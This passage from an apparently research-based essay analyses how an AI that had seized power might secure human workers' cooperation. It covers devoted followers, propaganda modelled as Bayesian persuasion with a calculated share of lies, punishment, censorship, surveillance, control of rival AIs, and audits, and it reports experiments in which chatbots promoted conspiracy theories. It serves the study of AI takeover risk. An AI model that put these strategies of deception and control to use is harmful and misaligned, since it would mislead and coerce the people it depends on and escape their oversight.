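OpenAI published the best-known estimate of how many people are affected in October 2025. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users:

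- attachment: 0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people
- possible psychosis or mania: 0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people

Neither figure is a count of devoted followers. About one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so many of the 560,000 would probably have been ill without ChatGPT. Most of the 1.2 million may only have preferred its company to other people's. By contrast, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people by November 2025 who had a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The number of people who would make serious sacrifices for a chatbot is somewhere between those 50 and the larger figures, perhaps in the thousands or tens of thousands, but that is a guess.

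A few users do seem to want a master. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026) used an AI to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that people were giving up their own judgment. In about 1 in 3,900 conversations, the user treated Claude as an absolute authority, in some cases calling it "Master" or "Daddy". This is the closest thing to accepted subordination in the evidence, but some of it may be role-play, and these users can end the conversation whenever they like.

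Brooks's case shows that an AI can get a person to make real sacrifices for a false belief, but the belief flattered him. ChatGPT told him he was a genius with a message for the world, while the slaveholders' catechism taught its pupils to do their best for a master who was hard to please. Millions of people may be willing to hear a flattering message from a machine, but it is unclear whether they would accept one that told them to serve such a master.

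### A devoted few or a mildly moved many

An AI might gain more from a few devoted helpers than from slightly improving everyone's opinion of it. If it depended on 50 million workers and 0.15% of them became devoted to it, it would have 75,000 followers. In 1989, the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. At that ratio, watching 50 million workers would take about 800,000 people. The AI would have less than a tenth of that number, but it could do the listening and filing itself and use people mainly for arrests and for work that cameras can't do.

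A small shift in the opinions of millions of people matters most when they vote. Moving everyone by 2 points could decide a close election, but it probably wouldn't stop the angriest thousand workers from planning a revolt. An informer might stop them, as slaves did when they reported Denmark Vesey's plot.

The helpers would also have to be competent. Someone who has stopped sleeping because of a supposed cosmic discovery would be an unreliable prison guard, and people who fall in love with chatbots may seldom be the engineers or army officers whom an AI would need most. But human leaders have won over skilled people. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 followers in Japan, including trained chemists, who made the nerve gas that the sect released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Followers also served the sect for years and gave it their savings, which is more than researchers have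 asked of participants in any experiment. An AI that chose its recruits carefully and spent years on each might do better than chatbots have done by accident.

Seventy-five thousand believers still couldn't do the work of 50 million people. They could guard the workers, united by their belief much as slaveholders were by theirs, but most of the workers would obey for the same reasons as Ben.

### What nobody has tested

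No experiment has tested whether an AI can get people to accept their own subordination for months, even when it harms them. The follow-up on British policies lasted up to ten months, but it measured opinions that people could hold without giving anything up. The donation experiment measured what people did, but they gave at most £1, and the money helped children. Allan Brooks suffered serious harm, but his is a single case, and the belief he suffered for made him important rather than subordinate.

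To get closer to the conditions of slaves and serfs, researchers could hire several hundred people for six months of ordinary work under an AI supervisor. The supervisor would regularly argue to half of them that it deserved its authority over them and that they should accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere. Later the researchers could compare how carefully the two groups worked when they thought nobody was checking, and how many in each turned down a better-paid job. Both results would measure the kind of sacrifice by which North judged an ideology's strength. Unlike slaves and serfs, the workers would be free to quit, and those who found the supervisor's arguments unbearable would probably leave first.

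## Whether people would believe an AI that ruled them

A worker under an AI government would know that it needed her labor, much as Charles Colcock Jones's listeners knew that he was a slaveholder. No experiment has reproduced her situation, but several researchers have told people that an AI was biased or had been instructed to persuade them, and measured how much less persuasive this made it.

### How much suspicion helps

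In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training material leaned toward the party they opposed. Others read the same warning and also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party. Altman has given money to both parties, so the researchers could make him look like an opponent to either side without saying anything false.

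The warning reduced ChatGPT's effect by 23%, or by 28% with the material about Altman. Among people who saw both, 22% gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34% of those who got no warning. They also wrote and argued back more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. A milder notice that AI systems can be biased despite their makers' efforts had no detectable effect.

Economists agreed with ChatGPT in these conversations, so suspicion mostly kept people from correcting mistaken beliefs. This is a problem for Binder's idea that an AI could win people over with true evidence that a deal benefits them, because workers who distrusted a ruling AI might reject its evidence even when it was sound.

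A general warning can work if it mentions a motive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some of them read four sentences explaining that people can instruct an AI to persuade or manipulate, and that it may then present only one side. Reading this reduced the AI's effect on their political views by an estimated 48% (37% to 60% allowing for the margin of error). Also telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference, and their trust in AI in general hardly changed. The notice in the ChatGPT experiment may have failed because it described bias as a fault that companies were trying to fix.

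Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got a similar result with 1,500 British adults. Their chatbot moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no difference, because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Among people who were shown the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them, the effect was 6.3 points.

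Knowing an AI's purpose seems to remove about half of its effect on political views. Noticing an attempt at influence doesn't always make people resist it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), people who were ranking stocks recognized that an AI was using their personal information in its argument, but they still moved their rankings toward its recommendation and thought no worse of the AI.

Half is probably too high for a ruling AI, because a worker who thinks it is cheating her out of food has a much better reason for distrust than someone who has just read four sentences about chatbots. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may get used to a disclosure. A worker who had received good medical advice from the AI for years might seldom think about its motives, at least until it cut her rations.

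### Lies, half-truths and corrections

If listeners could tell true claims from false ones, distrust would harm honest speakers less and dishonest ones more. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can do this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, a later version of their paper on talking people into conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

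| AI | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
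| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When they weren't instructed to be truthful, these AIs promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. In the first two experiments, participants rated GPT-4o as equally unbiased whichever side it took, and said its arguments were stronger when it argued for the conspiracy. The participants had chosen theories they half believed, so an AI that argued for a theory was partly agreeing with them. A ruling AI telling workers that they were well off might not have that advantage.

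Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims reduced its power to mislead by roughly two thirds but hardly affected its power to debunk. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory it was told to promote, and often argued against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its usual effect. Checking each statement separately would turn up few errors, because GPT-4o misled people by selecting true facts that supported a false conclusion, much as the editors of the Slave Bible printed only genuine verses.

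Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against a theory or refused when the researchers told it to promote one, and belief fell by 14 points. An AI company can therefore build a model that resists orders to mislead people. But that wouldn't protect people from an AI that ruled on its own behalf and was willing to mislead them.

Corrections worked very well. After GPT-4o without safeguards promoted a theory, the researchers told people that it had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it started. The correction came immediately, before anyone had repeated the theory to friends or acted on it, so correction might do less against a belief held for years. Even so, a ruler who relied on lies would have good reason to stop others from correcting them.

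People were also reluctant to repeat a theory the AI had talked them into. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked them to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI had debunked the theory, the share of people willing to post against it rose by 22 percentage points. Promoting the theory changed what people were willing to post much less, even with models that had greatly changed their beliefs. If workers behave the same way, a ruler might convince each of them of a lie without making them want to repeat it to each other.

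### What a speaker with an obvious interest can achieve

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out how much a speaker can gain from listeners who reason perfectly and know exactly what the speaker wants. In their example, a prosecutor wants convictions whether or not defendants are guilty. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor decides what tests to run and which witnesses to call, but has to report everything the investigation finds. By designing the investigation cleverly, he gets convictions in 60% of cases.

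The same arithmetic applies to an AI and its workers. Suppose the workers think there is a 30% chance that the AI's rule benefits them, and they will cooperate willingly if their estimate reaches 50%. Imagine 100 equally likely situations, in 30 of which the rule does benefit them. If the AI says nothing, their estimate stays at 30% and they never cooperate willingly. If it always tells the truth, they cooperate willingly in the 30 situations where its rule benefits them.

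It can do better by mixing in some lies. It says "my rule benefits you" in all 30 situations where this is true and in 30 of the 70 where it is false. In the other 40, it admits that its rule harms them. A worker who hears the good message knows that the AI sends it in 60 situations and that it is true in 30:

30 ÷ 60 = 50%.

That is just enough for her to cooperate, so she willingly does so 60% of the time. The AI can't raise that share, because one more lie would make the message true in only 30 of 61 cases, or 49%, and she would stop cooperating.

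This works only if the workers know the policy and the AI follows it, even in the 40 situations where it must confess and would gain most from lying. If the AI could instead send any message without penalty or commitment, which economists call cheap talk, it would send the good message every time. The workers would know this, so the message wouldn't change their 30% estimate, and the AI would get no willing cooperation.

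Most rulers are somewhere in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models cases such as a central bank that is supposed to issue honest reports but sometimes has to say what a political leader wants. If the AI secretly overrode its own policy in a fifth of all situations, it would send the good message in 14 of the 70 bad ones regardless. It could make up for that by lying in only 16 others, and would still get 60%. But if it overrode the policy half the time, at least 35 of its good messages would be false:

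30 ÷ (30 + 35) ≈ 46%.

The workers would then never cooperate willingly, however honest the AI was the rest of the time. Willing cooperation ends suddenly because every worker in the example has the same opinion and the same threshold. With a more varied workforce, it would fall gradually.

### What could bind an AI to its word

The law makes the prosecutor report his findings. A ruling AI would have no court above it, so it would need some other way to make its promises believable.

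Human dictators can't edit the news minute by minute, so they partly commit themselves to a policy. Gitmez and Sonin (2023) point out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that dictators pass laws and appoint editors whose views people know, which lets readers judge how far to trust a favorable article. An AI could rewrite every message as it sent it. The ability to compose replies on the spot makes chatbots persuasive in experiments, but it would also make it harder for a ruling AI to show that it was following any fixed policy.

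An AI's concern for its reputation could replace a binding rule. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) cites earlier work showing that, under some conditions, a speaker who wants to stay credible can do about as well as one bound by such a rule. But the AI has reason to protect its reputation, or to keep a promise of future wages, only while it still needs its workers.

The AI could also let outsiders inspect its instructions and records. In the example, auditors who made it follow its policy would raise willing cooperation from zero to 60%. For this reason, a ruler with no respect for the truth might want some honest supervision.

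### How real listeners differ

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this theory in a laboratory. They varied the chance that a sender's announced plan would determine the message the receiver saw. When senders were free to lie, messages carried more information if the plan was more likely to bind, as the theory predicts. Receivers also paid more attention to plans that were more likely to bind.

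But real people trust speakers who have a stake in the outcome more than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2005) reports experiments in which senders told more of the truth than was in their interest, and receivers relied on them more than they should have. Fréchette and colleagues describe other experiments in which receivers were gullible, or weren't suspicious enough when a sender withheld information. A ruling AI could probably win some cooperation with worthless promises, and might gain if it quietly stopped publishing the ration figures.

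These players were strangers with no grievance against each other, whereas Jones's listeners had a long-standing one, and many of them rejected his message outright. Real workers also wouldn't know how often their ruler lies, and would have to guess from whether it kept its last promise. They could come to trust it too much after a series of true statements about small matters, or disbelieve it for years after one exposed lie about food.

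### Why punishment helps propaganda

Rulers seldom have to choose between persuasion and force. Gitmez and Sonin use a mathematical model to show how each can make the other more useful. In the model, citizens start with different opinions of their leader and are punished for opposing him.

In the workers' example, suppose the AI begins to punish people who refuse to cooperate. A worker who once needed a 50% chance that its rule benefits her may now settle for 40%. The AI can then send the good message more often:

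30 ÷ 0.40 = 75 situations.

It now lies in 45 of the 70 bad situations instead of 30, and gets cooperation 75% of the time instead of 60%. Gitmez and Sonin find the same pattern in their fuller model, where a ruler who can repress people more easily uses more repression and more propaganda. Jones seems to have had a similar idea, since he asked planters for armed patrols to go with his sermons.

Workers who hear the good message now think it is 40% likely to be true, down from 50%. They go along because refusing has become more dangerous. Propaganda and obedience can therefore both increase while belief falls.

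Removing opponents in advance has a similar effect. If the secret police arrest the strongest skeptics, the people who remain think better of the leader on average, and he can lie to them more. Gitmez and Sonin note that Stalin's terror of 1937–39 killed or imprisoned about 1.5 million people, around 1% of the Soviet population, and that a huge propaganda campaign accompanied it. They also cite Russia, where the government has jailed more critics and closed independent media since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

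The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman have argued that many modern dictators use propaganda in place of terror. That could be true at some times and not others, since a government may manage with propaganda while things go well and add force when they don't. An AI government would probably also be tempted to use force when things went badly, for example after a bad harvest.

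Some people may also cooperate only because they expect others to. Little's *Propaganda and credulity* (2017) models citizens who want to support a government that performs well but also want to be on the same side as everyone else. A few people believe the propaganda, and the rest know they will act on it. If fitting in matters enough, everyone behaves like a believer. This resembles Kuran's account of Eastern Europe, and it means an AI might need to fool only a minority.

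### Whether separate messages would help

AI could give every worker a different account of how well it governs. Experiments on tailoring have mostly tested whether an AI is more persuasive when it chooses arguments to suit each person, and they have found little benefit. But an AI ruler could also vary how much it lies to each worker.

Suppose a hopeful worker thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI's rule benefits her, and a doubtful one puts it at 20%. Both cooperate at 50%. By the earlier reasoning, the AI can lie to the hopeful worker in two thirds of bad situations but to the doubtful one in only a quarter. If its rule actually benefits them in 30 situations out of 100, separate messages win the hopeful worker's cooperation in

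30 + (2/3 × 70) ≈ 77 situations,

and the doubtful worker's in

30 + (1/4 × 70) ≈ 48.

The average is about 62. If both workers hear the same message, the AI does best by lying only as often as the doubtful worker will tolerate. Each worker then cooperates in about 48 situations.

But the hopeful worker would rather read the doubtful worker's news, because it contains fewer lies. If people can choose their source, she will switch, and the advantage of separate messages disappears. Gitmez and Sonin prove that in their model, when each citizen picks one source, a dictator can never do better with private messages than with a single public one.

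Gitmez and Sonin note that the result fails if a dictator knows each person's attitudes and can keep people away from other sources. Such a dictator would gain from sending separate messages. They consider this unrealistic for human rulers, because skeptics hide their opinions for fear of punishment. An AI that had talked with everybody for years might guess those opinions much better than a secret police force could. But to benefit, it would still have to keep a hopeful worker from seeing what it told her doubtful colleague.

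### Controlling the news

A ruler that lies needs to keep corrections out and stop its subjects from comparing what they have heard. Censorship of news can work partly because people don't go looking for what they are missing. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone changed little, since few students used it to read blocked political news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some of them to read foreign news, those students kept reading it afterward and became more critical of the government.

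Foreign media can increase support for a ruler. In *Opium for the Masses*, Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller (2009) compared East Germans who could receive West German television with people around Dresden, who mostly couldn't. Those who could receive it were more satisfied with life in East Germany and more supportive of its government, probably because they watched mainly for entertainment. An AI ruler might therefore benefit from allowing foreign films while blocking foreign news.

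A worker would know how much food she had, whatever the AI censored. The AI could mislead her about how much other people had, or about why there wasn't more. It would also have to let some accurate information circulate, because an engineer repairing a power station has to know what is wrong with it.

### Listening to private conversations

Slaves could discuss a sermon in the quarters after the master had gone home. An AI with microphones in every phone and earpiece could hear conversations like these, identify whoever was correcting its claims, and respond before the correction spread. People who suspected this would say less, so each would find it harder to learn how many others agreed.

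Monitoring what people say would make it harder for an AI ruler to learn what they think. In *Information Control in Autocracies*, a research review, Talgatova (2026) stresses that autocrats need accurate information about grievances and support from the people they rule. People who know that someone is listening tend to praise the government. The AI could still learn from behavior, such as how quickly people work when they think a camera is broken, but it might not hear that a machine was dangerous until it failed.

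A ruler may gain little from restricting only some of the communication between citizens. In the model in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, propaganda is most effective when citizens share almost no information or almost all of it, and less effective in between. An AI that depended on skilled workers might find it hard to keep communication near zero, because the people who run a chip factory have to talk to each other. Even if the AI insisted on relaying every word through their earpieces, they could still talk directly when they ate lunch together.

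### Whether other AIs would be independent

In the conspiracy experiments, a copy of the AI that had told the lies corrected them when given different instructions. Allan Brooks gave up his supposed discovery after he asked a different company's chatbot about it. A ruler would therefore need to control every AI that its workers could reach, including old models on private laptops. An offline model couldn't tell a worker how much grain was in the warehouse that morning, but it could tell her what questions to ask and draw on what people had written before the AI took over.

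Rival AIs might repeat the ruling AI's claims even if it didn't control the companies that made them. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, showed how this already happens with human governments. In one large public collection of training text, 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

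The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an openly available model, on this kind of material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial chatbots showed a similar slant. People who compared the chatbots' Chinese and English answers to the same questions judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's institutions and leaders in 75% of cases.

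Across 37 countries, Waight and colleagues also found that chatbots described governments that allow less press freedom more favorably when answering in the local language. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that state media caused the slant, but the training experiment makes that a likely explanation.

English text gave the chatbots a partly independent view of China. An AI that ruled the whole world could fill the text in every language with its own account, and later models would be trained on it. Models trained before the takeover would be more reliable sources, though their information would become more outdated each year. A ruler with an AI rival in another country would find it harder to control all the text, but workers would then have to judge between two AIs that both stood to gain something from them.

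### Outside audits

Auditors could do some of the comparing for them, by asking the AI the same question while posing as a hopeful worker and then as a doubtful one, or by checking its announcements against what was in the warehouses. For commercial chatbots, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of persuasive intent to be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport the instructions it gave its chatbot. Velez and colleagues expect overt persuasion by an AI company to be easier to regulate than covert persuasion. Binding disclosure and regulation both depend on a government separate from the AI.

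Under an AI government, workers would have to win audits by bargaining, much as slaves defended their gardens and holidays by breaking hoes. Tens of millions of workers with skills the AI couldn't replace would have some leverage, and the AI would gain credibility by agreeing to audits. It would gain just as much from auditors who only appeared independent, as long as nobody found out. Workers could protect themselves somewhat by choosing the auditors and having them visit the warehouses in person, but the auditors would still depend on the AI for their rations.
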